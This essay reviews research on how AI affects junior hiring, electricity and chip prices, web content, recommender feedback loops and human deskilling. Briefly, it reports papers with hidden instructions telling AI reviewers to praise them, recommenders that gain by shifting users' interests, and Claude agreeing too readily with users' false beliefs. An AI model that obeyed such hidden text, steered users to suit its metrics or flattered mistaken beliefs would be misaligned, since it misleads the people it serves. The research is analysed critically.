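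But Humlum and Vestergaard also looked at hiring, including of young workers, and still found no effect. By contrast, *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) discusses a 2025 study by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that firms adopting AI slowed their junior hiring. Studies also differ on the role of remote work. Rost and Stephany cite work by Lambert and Schindler in which the link between AI and junior hiring weakens after accounting for remote work, whereas the Stanford gap persists.

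The Danish records end half a year before Raymond and Dillon's and mostly concern general chatbots, while Copilot is a tool for programmers. The most plausible reading is that AI has reduced junior hiring in programming, at least at large firms. The junior programmers whom large firms turned away may have found work at smaller ones. For other office jobs, it is still hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused.

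### Whether training still pays

A student choosing a career has to guess what a skill will be worth many years later. Suppose a degree costs $150,000 in fees and lost wages and then raises pay by $20,000 a year. If the student discounts future income by 5% a year and expects a long career, the extra pay is worth about 20,000/0.05, or $400,000. Now suppose there is also a probability h each year that AI will permanently wipe out the advantage. The extra pay is then worth

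20,000 / (0.05 + h)

If h is 5%, this is $200,000, and the degree still brings in more than it costs. If h is 10%, it is about $133,000, and the degree costs more than it brings in. Students might therefore stop training for a job before AI can do it and while employers still pay well for it.

American students have begun to turn away from computer science. According to Fortune (2026), undergraduate enrolment in the field at four-year institutions was 8.4% lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. The National Student Clearinghouse, which collects these figures, reports that graduate enrolment fell by 14% in autumn 2025, while total enrolment across all subjects rose by 1%. Some students may have chosen related subjects instead, as TechSpot reports that data science remains popular at Berkeley. The weak job market for programmers would have put students off even without AI, and a drop in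 foreign students probably explains part of the graduate decline.

Students have returned to computer science before. The number of degrees in the subject fell by about a third in the years after the dot-com crash, then grew to well above its old peak. But new students still take years to become experienced engineers.

Employers have their own reason to invest less in training, which is the free-rider problem that Krakauer and his coauthors found among niche constructors. A firm can pay to train a programmer and then lose them to a rival. Junior programmers used to cover part of the cost by doing routine work, some of which AI now does. Each firm may then prefer to hire people trained elsewhere, until too few firms are training anyone. Among the German managers who said they needed entry-level staff, 31% expected AI to reduce such hiring over the next two years, 5.5% expected AI to increase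 it, and most expected no effect.

Raymond and Dillon's data contain one encouraging sign. The firms hired about 13% fewer people from outside for experienced software roles, but moved as many of their own employees into those roles as before. If knowing the firm's own systems is becoming more valuable, firms have a reason to keep training people.

### Competing with AI for chips and electricity

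The value of a wage also depends on prices, and AI uses some of the same resources as people. In one extension of their model, Korinek and Suh add a resource whose supply can't grow, such as minerals, and give it a tenth of all income. Machines take over only 1% of the remaining tasks each year, which is slow enough for wages to grow forever in the basic model. With the fixed resource, wages peak after about ten years, and after twenty-five years labour is no longer scarcer than capital. This happens because the resource limits how much capital is worth building, so investment can't keep up with automation.

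Memory chips are a current example of such competition. Phones and computers need them, and so do AI data centres, whose demand has made the chips scarce and more expensive. Manufacturers can build more factories, so the shortage should ease, but that takes years. Meanwhile, higher prices are hardest on people who can afford only a cheap phone, including those who have never used the AI systems that run on these chips.

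The effect on electricity prices is less uniform. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of thirteen eastern US states, pays power plants to guarantee they will be available. The price of this guarantee rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to about $270 for 2025–26. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of the cost, or more than 60%, to existing and expected data centres, which also do work other than AI. But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that between 2019 and 2024, average retail prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew faster. A grid has large fixed costs, and new customers share them. Data centres therefore raise bills mainly where they are built faster than new power plants and lines.

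### Income and influence

People's income can rise while their influence over the economy falls. Suppose half of the workers in the task model go on strike. With no automation, output falls by half. When machines can do 60% of tasks, output falls by 39%, even though workers then earn more than two and a half times their original wage. At 80%, it falls by 17%, and under full automation by 10%. If capital then grew to 99 times the workforce, the strike would reduce output by 0.5%. Rising pay is therefore weak evidence that people are keeping their bargaining power, and a universal income could replace lost wages without restoring that power.

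So far, the labour-market studies have found little change in average pay and fewer openings for some beginners, but none measures workers' influence. A young programmer with fewer places to apply is probably in a worse position to ask for a raise or refuse an order, but nobody has shown that workers as a whole have lost power because of AI. Restrepo thinks the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today, but writes that "we would not be missed" under general automation.

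## How AI changes the informational environment

Programmers who got an error message they didn't understand used to search the web. They often found a page on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site, where someone had already asked about the error and someone else had answered. That page stayed up for the next person. Now programmers can ask an AI system, which will probably answer faster, but the conversation is private, so no one else can find it.

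People adapt to the information around them as well as to what employers pay for. AI is now involved at every stage of supplying that information. It writes web pages, ranks them, reads them and learns from whatever stays online.

### How much of the web AI writes

The most careful estimate, from Visokay, Pan and colleagues' *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), is that about 24% of web pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. It is based on 5.1 million pages sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This growth is fast, but 24% is far below the 90% by 2026 that Europol, the EU's police agency, forecast in 2022, as reported in Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

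All such figures depend on detectors, programs that guess from the style of a text whether AI wrote it. Suppose a detector catches a share s of the AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of the human ones. If the true share of AI pages is p, the detector flags r = sp + f(1 − p) of all pages, so

p = (r − f) / (s − f)

Visokay and colleagues estimated the false-positive rate, f, from pages archived before 2022, when hardly anyone was publishing AI text, and the detection rate, s, from test texts of known origin. Their main detector, Open Pangram, caught about 72% of fully AI-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages. It also flagged 4.5% of the old English pages and 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. Mixed pages make up a quarter of the sample, so correcting for false positives matters a great deal. A second detector, added as an independent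 check on the English and mixed pages, was hardly better than chance on real web pages. The estimate therefore rests mostly on one detector, and the stated range of 22.9% to 24.4% is probably too narrow.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026, while Visokay and colleagues estimate 33% for pages only in English. Both teams used Common Crawl and Open Pangram. Pew didn't correct for detection errors, but that explains little of the gap. The detector flagged about 1% of .com pages in 2021 and 2022, which suggests a false positive rate of roughly 1%. If it also catches 72% of AI pages, the correction raises Pew's 10% to only 13%. To reach 33%, Pew's method would have to miss more than 70% of the AI pages. That could happen if most of them are human drafts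 that AI has touched up, because Pew counted only pages with "significant signs" of AI authorship. So perhaps a tenth of English pages are largely written by AI and another fifth contain some AI editing, though neither study measured that split.

Corrections like these work for large samples but not for a single text. In October 2026, the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and Visokay and colleagues report that the question was unresolved when they wrote.

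Both counts include old pages, so the share among new ones is higher. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* that AI had written or helped write about 35% of newly published websites by mid-2025. None of these studies covers most social media, where posts are often behind a login and too short for detectors.

Dolezal and colleagues also found that AI pages were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than human pages, and that their average score for positive sentiment was about twice as high. Even the AI pages differed greatly, with a similarity score of 0.070, compared with 0.053 for human pages, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The team found no significant evidence that the web had become less accurate or more uniform in style as AI text spread, although most of the American adults they surveyed thought it had. They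 tested this with only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed an effect.

### Supply and attention

AI-generated content can make up a large share of what is published but a small share of what people read or listen to. The music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, and on peak days they make up more than half of all uploads (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). They account for only 1–3% of streams. Up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025, typically because someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If 85% is right, real people listening to AI tracks account for less than half a percent of all streams.

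Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, and its *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) attributes their low share of streams to this policy. The low share therefore may not mean that people don't want AI music. New tracks also compete with decades of older music, so even a popular new source would take a while to gain a large share of listening. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people couldn't tell two AI songs from a human one. AI tracks might get a much larger share of streams on a service that recommended them like any others. Deezer sells its detection software to other companies, so it has some interest in making the problem look large and its solution effective.

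AI text is less common on well-connected websites. Visokay and colleagues ranked domains by how many other important domains link to them. They found AI text on 27.5% of pages in the least connected group, which includes small businesses and personal sites, and on 11.6% in the most connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union. Someone who followed links at random would therefore see AI text less often than the overall figure of 24% suggests.

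### How a recommender changes its own users

Deezer deliberately chose what to recommend, but most online services leave individual recommendations to software that learns from what people click. The software's predictions affect what people see, and therefore what they click next. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) studies this kind of loop. In one of its examples, a bank expects a customer to default and charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

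Another of their examples, a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, can be recast as a news site. Suppose that readers, left alone, click on 60% of the sports stories they see and 40% of the politics stories. The recommender predicts a click rate of 0.5 + θ for sports and 0.5 − θ for politics, so the right value of θ is 0.1. Call this natural value μ. But when the site promotes sports, readers develop more of a taste for it, and the click rate for sports becomes 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε measures the recommender's influence. Each new version learns from the clicks that the previous one helped produce:

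θ_{t+1} = μ + εθ_t

Let ε be 0.3. The first version learns from readers whom no recommender has influenced, so it sets θ to 0.1 and predicts that readers will click on 60% of sports stories. Once it is running, they click on 63%. The second version learns from those clicks and sets θ to 0.13, which raises the click rate to 63.9%. Further retraining moves θ toward μ/(1 − ε), or about 0.143, and the click rate toward 64.3%.

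At that point the predictions are exactly right and retraining changes nothing, which Perdomo and colleagues call performative stability. A site that checked only accuracy would see no problem, even though the recommender has changed the readers whose clicks it now predicts accurately. With stronger influence, the process may never settle at a moderate value. If ε were 1, θ would rise by 0.1 with each version until readers clicked on every sports story and no politics stories.

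Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people's behaviour isn't too sensitive to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the guarantee to many more problems, and *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) reports similar results for retraining language models. These results cover only whether retraining converges, and it can converge on an outcome that readers would not have chosen.

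The recommender in the example could lower its error further by exaggerating readers' preference for sports. At a θ of 0.25, it predicts a 75% click rate for sports, while the real rate is 67.5%. Its average squared error still falls from 0.230 to 0.225, because readers with lopsided tastes are easier to predict. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this strategy, because each round treats readers' behavior as fixed.

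Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, asked when a learning system would improve its performance by changing the data it encounters. They point out that a recommender can change its users' interests or who its users are. Suppose it predicts half of its 100 users with 90% accuracy and the other half with 60%, for an average of 75%. If it drives away 25 of the less predictable users, its average rises to 80%, even though its predictions for the remaining users are no more accurate.

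In the simplest tests by Krueger and colleagues, ordinary learning systems ignored such opportunities. When the researchers added population-based training, which repeatedly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, some systems began to exploit them. In a simulated news service, the same method made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. The researchers had programmed the simulated users' interests to be changeable, so the result is not evidence about real readers. But it suggests that selection among recommenders can favour those that change their users, even if nobody asks for it. A company that tests several versions of a recommender for months and keeps the one with the best results is applying a similar kind of selection.

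*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler, Widmer and Zhuravskaya, 2026) provides some of the better evidence on real readers, from a seven-week experiment on the social network X. Users who switched from a chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved toward more conservative positions on some issues. Users who switched the other way did not move back. The algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was off. In the coin model, by contrast, behaviour depends only on the current recommender, so readers would return to 60% as soon as it stopped.

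### Machines as readers and buyers

AI systems also increasingly read for people. A Pew study of browsing in March 2025 found that people clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of Google visits with an AI summary, compared with 15% of those without one. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of questions that trigger a summary. AI agents can visit online shops, compare products and buy one, so sellers may have to get a program to select their product before any person sees it.

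Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *AI-AI Bias*, tested whether language models favor text written by language models. They had models write new descriptions of 109 products from a shopping site, based on the products' listed features. The same or other models then had to recommend one of two listings for the same product, one with the human description and one with the AI description. GPT-4 chose the listing GPT-4 had written 87% or 88% of the time, depending on the writing prompt. When asked which of two scientific papers belonged in a literature review, GPT-4 chose the one with the AI-written abstract 77% of the time.

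To check whether the AI descriptions were simply better, the team showed the texts to human research assistants without revealing who had written them. The assistants chose the GPT-4 abstracts 60% of the time but the GPT-4 product descriptions only 28% of the time, so the evidence for a bias is good for products and unclear for papers. The human sample was small, and some models tended to pick whichever option came first, which could hide part of their preference. Laurito and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and one small model had almost no preference, so the same percentages may not hold for current agents.

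The numbers still show how sellers' incentives could flip. Leaving out the cases where the assistants had no preference, people chose the AI description about 30% of the time. If agents make a share a of all purchases and choose it 88% of the time, it wins

0.30 + 0.58a

of the comparisons. It does better than the human description once a passes about a third. From then on, sellers gain by using AI text, although most people would still rather read the human version. This resembles the switch in the two-gene model, where selection changed direction once the resource passed one half. It would also meet the second criterion for niche construction, because the agents' choices differ from those people would have made.

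Some writers already write for machines. In July 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found 17 research papers containing instructions for AI reviewers to praise them, hidden in white or tiny type. Many websites now offer plain-text versions for AI systems, which is harmless and may be useful. The risk for human readers is that writers will adapt pages to an audience with different preferences, as earthworms adapted the forest soil to their own needs.

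### What people no longer add

When someone posts a question in public, the answer can help anyone who later has the same problem. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024) measured how ChatGPT affected this kind of sharing in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then of little use. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. The losses extended beyond duplicate and beginners' questions. By May 2025, people were asking about as few questions a month on Stack Overflow as in 2009, when the site was new. The site had been shrinking before ChatGPT, so AI doesn't explain the whole decline.

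The evidence on Wikipedia is weaker. The Wikimedia Foundation reported in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, and it blamed AI answers and social media. This figure measures visits rather than edits, but editors and donors mostly start out as readers. Bots that collect Wikipedia's pages also add to its costs. In April 2025 the foundation estimated that bots accounted for 35% of page views but at least 65% of its most expensive traffic.

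A collection of answers can still seem useful long after people stop adding to it. Suppose that 10% of answers go out of date each year and new ones replace them. If contributions then fall by 90%, the number of useful answers drops to 63% of its original level after five years and 41% after ten. Models of niche construction have the same kind of lag. As a result, AI systems can keep giving good answers from old pages for some time after people stop writing new ones.

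AI systems can still learn from manuals, code they have run and conversations with users after people stop posting on forums, so knowledge doesn't necessarily disappear. But the AI company keeps those conversations to itself, whereas anyone could read the forum posts. This partial monopoly gives the company a reason to keep gathering knowledge, as in Krakauer's model, but leaves less for everyone else, including rival developers and people who can't pay.

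### Training on AI text

The text that stays online also trains later models. Suppose models use some turn of phrase twice as often as the text they learned from, and let m be a model's rate relative to that of human writers. If AI text makes up a share λ of the training data, then

m_{t+1} = 2[(1 − λ) + λm_t]

A first model that learns only from people uses the phrase at twice the human rate. If λ is 0.24, as in the web estimate for August 2026, later models level off at about 2.9 times the human rate. If λ is 0.5, the rate rises from 2 to 3, 4 and 5 times the human rate and keeps rising. A review of the field, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes a more general proof that retraining on generated data converges if the generated share is small enough.

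On web pages published since ChatGPT came out, Bestvater and colleagues found that the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" nearly tripled in frequency between early 2023 and early 2026, and em dashes roughly doubled. More AI text on the web could explain both increases, with or without a feedback loop between models' output and their training data. Developers can also break such a loop by filtering the data or correcting a model's style late in training.

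Training on AI text can make a model lose rare habits as well as exaggerate common ones. Suppose a model mentions some local custom at the same rate as its training data, in an average of one text per 1,000, and a new model is trained on 1,000 of its texts. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the custom, in which case the new model never learns of it and can't pass it on, much as a small population can lose its last copy of an allele. Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that when each model is trained on its predecessor's output, the models lose rare content first and eventually produce nonsense. They called this model collapse. But Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same year that the damage stays limited if developers keep the original human data and add the AI text to it.

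Developers can do that because the old human text still exists. Dolezal and colleagues argue that their 35% figure makes collapse a practical concern for the first stage of training, where models learn from web text, but probably not for the later stages, which mostly use other data. They leave open whether collapse would occur on a web with text from many different models. The strong AI models of 2026 have learned from a web with plenty of AI text, so any damage so far can't have been severe enough to stop progress. It could still have reduced variety somewhat, which the usual tests of ability don't measure.

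### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He, Chugh and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) proposed a feedback loop between AI models and people's beliefs. Models learn beliefs from what people write and repeat them to users, who become more confident in those beliefs and write accordingly. Later models then learn from that writing. Over many rounds, the range of opinions could narrow and a false belief could become very hard to dislodge.

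Lock-in is not new. *The dynamics of cultural systems* mentions keyboards and railway gauges, which are hard to replace because so many typists and trains already depend on them. Beliefs would be hard to replace because too few people disagree with them, or because a model has too few places to learn that people disagree.

Qiu and colleagues reproduced the effect in simulations. They also found that the range of ideas in real ChatGPT conversations dropped suddenly after new versions came out, and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also attract different users or tasks, which is hard to rule out from the data.

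Later work supports individual links in the loop. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models improved posts that people had written on contested topics. On average, edits by one of the models, Google's Gemma 3, made posts more favourable to the subject under discussion, such as feminism, on every topic except atheism. When the models were asked for their opinions, their answers about atheism were positive, but their edits tended to make posts less favourable to it. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore a poor way to predict the slant of its edits.

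Such shifts may not affect what people do. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) found that petitions became slightly more positive in tone after the platform added an AI writing tool, but their outcomes didn't change. Dolezal and colleagues measured convergence across web pages, but readers may not have changed their minds. Nobody seems to have traced a belief from people to a model, back to people and into the next model. The hypothesis that beliefs circulate this way is plausible, but there is still little evidence for it.

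### How far this resembles ecological inheritance

Of everything AI changes, the store of online text is probably the closest counterpart to ecological inheritance. Like a beaver's lake, it outlasts its makers. People can inherit it at any age and from strangers, and it affects which later models and writing habits succeed.

Unlike a lake, which its fish can't avoid, a song changes almost nothing if nobody plays it. The effect of stored content depends on search engines, recommenders and agents, and their owners can change what these systems favour within days without deleting anything. Text also carries a message, which a lake does not, so an AI-written page can both change the conditions that other writers face and teach its readers something. Biologists would count the teaching as cultural transmission.

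Text is also easy to copy, so an earlier version of the store can survive alongside the present one, unlike the stream before the dam. Common Crawl still holds its pages from before 2022, and Visokay and colleagues used them to measure their detectors' errors. Developers can also train on them. But these archives can't contain answers about software released in 2026, so someone still has to work those out and post them where others can read them.

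## How people's skills and habits adapt to AI

Working out an answer that nobody has posted yet takes skill, and people keep most skills by using them. Once AI can do a task, someone who used to do it may learn a new skill, such as checking the AI's work. They may also leave the task to the AI and gradually get worse at it.

*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical future in which AI diagnosis is standard in radiology. Senior radiologists get worse at reading scans unaided because they rarely do it. Juniors train on scans that the AI has already marked, so they may never learn to read scans independently. Seniors can practise again, but juniors need a teacher, and they may not find one if the seniors have retired and hospitals no longer train anyone on unmarked scans.

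### Experienced doctors

The best-known evidence that people lose existing skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI systems can draw a box around suspected growths on the screen.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI assistance for colonoscopy. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients or the season could explain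 part of the drop. The review's search found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

A Norwegian trial has since found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they gave it up. This is how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

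| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients, while the Norwegians had stopped. The loss may therefore be temporary. The experienced Norwegians may also not have lost any skill, since AI didn't help them even when it was on and they may never have relied on it.

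The trial could also have missed a real loss. For the experienced doctors, its margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which might have hidden a decline. Three of the seven also did no more than 25 colonoscopies each in that phase.

Learning with AI might even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later scored better on quality measures than doctors who had trained without it. However, the comparison was retrospective and included only six doctors.

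### Beginners

Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that the trial took place in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, with four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. One group practised with textbooks and notes. A second group had these and a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and a third had a chatbot tutor that gave teacher-written hints instead of answers.

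Pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the textbook group on the practice problems, then 17% worse on an exam without it. The guarded tutor removed most of the harm. Pupils took the exam in the same session as the practice, so the trial measured only that day's learning and didn't measure whether they would have caught up later.

Adults learning at work can have the same problem. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 mostly junior programmers to write code with a software library they had never used. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the correct code on request. On a quiz right afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others about 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group hadn't finished the coding task significantly faster.

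Anthropic, which published the study, sorted the AI users by how they worked. Twelve asked for explanations or checked that they understood the code, and they averaged about 69% on the test, as well as the programmers who coded by hand. Another twelve let the AI do most of the writing or debugging and averaged about 33%. The programmers chose how to use the AI, so the first twelve may have scored higher because they were more curious or more able. Nobody tested them again later.

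Some of the apparent loss of skill after using AI may be a loss of patience. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people, two on fractions and one on reading. In the first, people who had just had AI help solved 57% of the final fraction problems without it, compared with 74% for people who never had it. But the team's method of excluding weak participants probably removed more of them from the group without AI. When a second experiment fixed this, the gap was smaller, with scores of 71% and 77%.

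Ten minutes is too short to forget fractions, but the AI group had missed some practice on the harder problems. They may also have become less willing to struggle, since they skipped more of the final problems in the first experiment. The difference in skipping was smaller in the second experiment and could have been due to chance. Pay didn't depend on correct answers in either experiment, so participants lost no money by giving up. People who said they had used the AI mainly for answers did worst, while those who said they had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI.

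Other experiments have found learning gains. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students randomly assigned to a group that could use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on a test without AI immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later, though the second gap might be due to chance (p = 0.068). The few students who mainly had AI write for them handed in better essays on the first day, but a week later their unaided essays were no better than anyone else's.

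Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, which is respectable for an educational intervention. But many of those experiments tested specially designed tutors. In the Turkish trial, for example, pupils with the guarded tutor scored 0.18 standard deviations higher than pupils with the ordinary chatbot.

The American students also had little to gain by finishing early, unlike students at home, who can stop working when they are done. Those with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading, and total study time stayed the same.

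### Outside the laboratory

Many students seem to use AI to do their coursework. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics course, to compare word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving points on a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT came out, the time spent on word problems relative to graph problems fell by 27% among college students, by 31% among high-school students and hardly at all among ten-year-olds. There was no such difference between the two kinds of problem in supervised placement tests, where students couldn't easily use AI.

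Students also seem to have learned less. On randomly assigned questions in supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60% of word problems right, they would now get about 53%. This estimate is based on only 6,698 answers, and the true fall in the odds could be from 2% to 44%. The study also had no direct data on who used AI. Four of its five authors work for McGraw Hill, which sells ALEKS.

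*The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils for up to 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18% and the time they spent on each assignment fell from 64 to 45 minutes. Within six months, their scores on closed-book exams were 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. The loss on entrance exams reached 18% for college and 24% for high school, but it took about two years to appear in full, so short experiments would miss it.

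About four-fifths of the AI users finished homework so fast, and with such good marks, that they had probably outsourced it. The rest took as long as pupils without AI and lost little. But pupils chose when to start using AI, and reported the date from memory or their account records. A pupil who turns to AI because they have stopped caring about school would probably have slipped anyway, so the true effect may be smaller. The estimated loss after five months of use shrank from about 25% in early 2023 to 16% by June 2025, which suggests that pupils or teachers were adapting.

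How easily people can get AI help and how schools arrange practice both seem to affect people's skills. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment with logic puzzles in which people asked for AI help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, tracked undergraduates for seven weeks. Students who had to recall the material at intervals did better than those who studied with AI however they liked.

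Competitions that ban AI give people a reason to keep practising. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examines the records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site where programmers practise for contests. Users whose practice patterns suggested that AI was replacing their effort generally improved more slowly, but this was not true of those who had reached elite contests that ban AI. One explanation is that these contests select for people who use AI to practise better rather than to avoid practice. In niche construction terms, AI-free tests preserve part of the old selective environment.

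### When the teachers go

When one person forgets a skill, it has little effect on others as long as someone still teaches it. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how that teaching could fail. Experts have tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words, and novices acquire it only by working beside them. Novices pay for this training by accepting lower wages. They can't borrow to pay for it instead, because lenders can't verify what they are learning. If AI takes over the routine work that made novices useful, they have less to offer experts in return for training.

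*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) predicts that cutting junior posts will have the same effect, but the fall in junior programming jobs is too recent to have caused a shortage of senior programmers.

Such a shortage could go unnoticed for a long time. Suppose experts work for 30 years after qualifying, and a novice needs five years of working beside an expert to qualify. If a profession stops taking novices, two-thirds of its experts are still working ten years later, and all of them are experienced. After 25 years, a sixth are left, and all of them will retire within five years, so a novice who started then could not finish training unless someone put off retirement.

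AI could fill some of the gap by teaching novices itself. But Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues (2026) in which practicing with an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones.

### Handing over judgement

People also ask AI to make personal decisions for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful cases in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work for Anthropic. The researchers consider people disempowered to the extent that they have false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that aren't authentically their own, or act against their values. Claude models screened the conversations and rated how likely each was to push the user toward one of these outcomes.

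About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) carried a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs. Most often, Claude had agreed too readily with something the user already believed, such as that relatives or the police were spying on them. Severe cases of users handing moral judgements or personal decisions over to Claude were rarer. With moderate cases included, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle and below 1% in software development. Some users sent romantic messages that Claude had written and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

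The researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations, and that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. These are probably undercounts, because someone who regrets following advice may never come back to say so. Users gave a thumbs-up to riskier conversations more often than to others, so a company that trained its models to win such ratings could make the problem worse. Among conversations with user feedback, risky cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the kind of user who leaves feedback may also have changed.

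Because the study looked at conversations one at a time, it couldn't track whether anyone's judgement got worse over a year, or compare users with similar people who don't use AI. Its rates are also per conversation, not per person. And its definition of disempowerment deliberately leaves out most loss of skill. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. The low rates are therefore mildly reassuring about Claude's advice, but they are almost no evidence about whether people are losing skills.

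### An unused skill and a lost gene

A pupil who lets AI do the homework resembles an organism undergoing compensated trait loss, in which the organism loses an ability because a partner supplies it. Practice takes time, so letting a skill go saves time immediately. Coninx points out in *The Dark Side of Niche Construction* that a change can help on one timescale and harm on another. Copying an answer gets tonight's homework done but lowers the pupil's marks in an exam two years later.

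But someone who hasn't used a skill for a year can usually relearn it faster than they first learned it, and can ask people who never stopped using it, so the loss is unlike a lineage's loss of a gene. A better comparison is the parasitic wasps that seemed to have lost the ability to make fat, since at least one species still had it and used it when food was low in fat. Likewise, the Polish doctors may have been watching the screen less closely while still remembering what an adenoma looks like. In the wasp simulations, even rare use preserved the ability to switch fat production on. Occasional practice without AI might protect human skills too, but we would need to test people to learn how much practice is enough.

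A lost skill becomes harder to recover as the people who have it disappear. The US Naval Academy stopped requiring celestial navigation in the late 1990s and brought it back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS. This was fairly easy, because the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it and the method is in books. A surgeon's sense of how hard to pull on a stitch is less fully recorded in books. If everyone who had it were gone, new surgeons would have to rediscover it by trial and error, with nobody to tell them when they had got it right. That is much closer to waiting for a lost allele to reappear by mutation, although people can search on purpose.

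Someone who never learned the skill can't relearn it, even in the first year. A generation of such people could grow up while many experts were still working.

### Freed for other work

Handing a skill over to a tool has often turned out well. Hardly anyone works out square roots by hand now, and engineers use the time for more interesting problems. In *Becoming human in the age of AI*, the archaeologist Högberg (2026) argues that people and their ancestors have depended on tools for some three million years, and that human minds are flexible enough to develop along with AI too. His article is theoretical and has no data on whether this is happening, and he leaves open whether people are gaining "new cognitive strengths" or only new dependencies.

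The calculator is a good precedent for AI only if two conditions hold for AI too. One is that people don't need the old skill to supervise the machine. Calculators are so reliable that almost nobody checks them, but programmers still have to catch mistakes in AI-written code, and Shen and Tamkin's AI group fell furthest behind at finding errors. This would matter less if AI became as reliable as a calculator.

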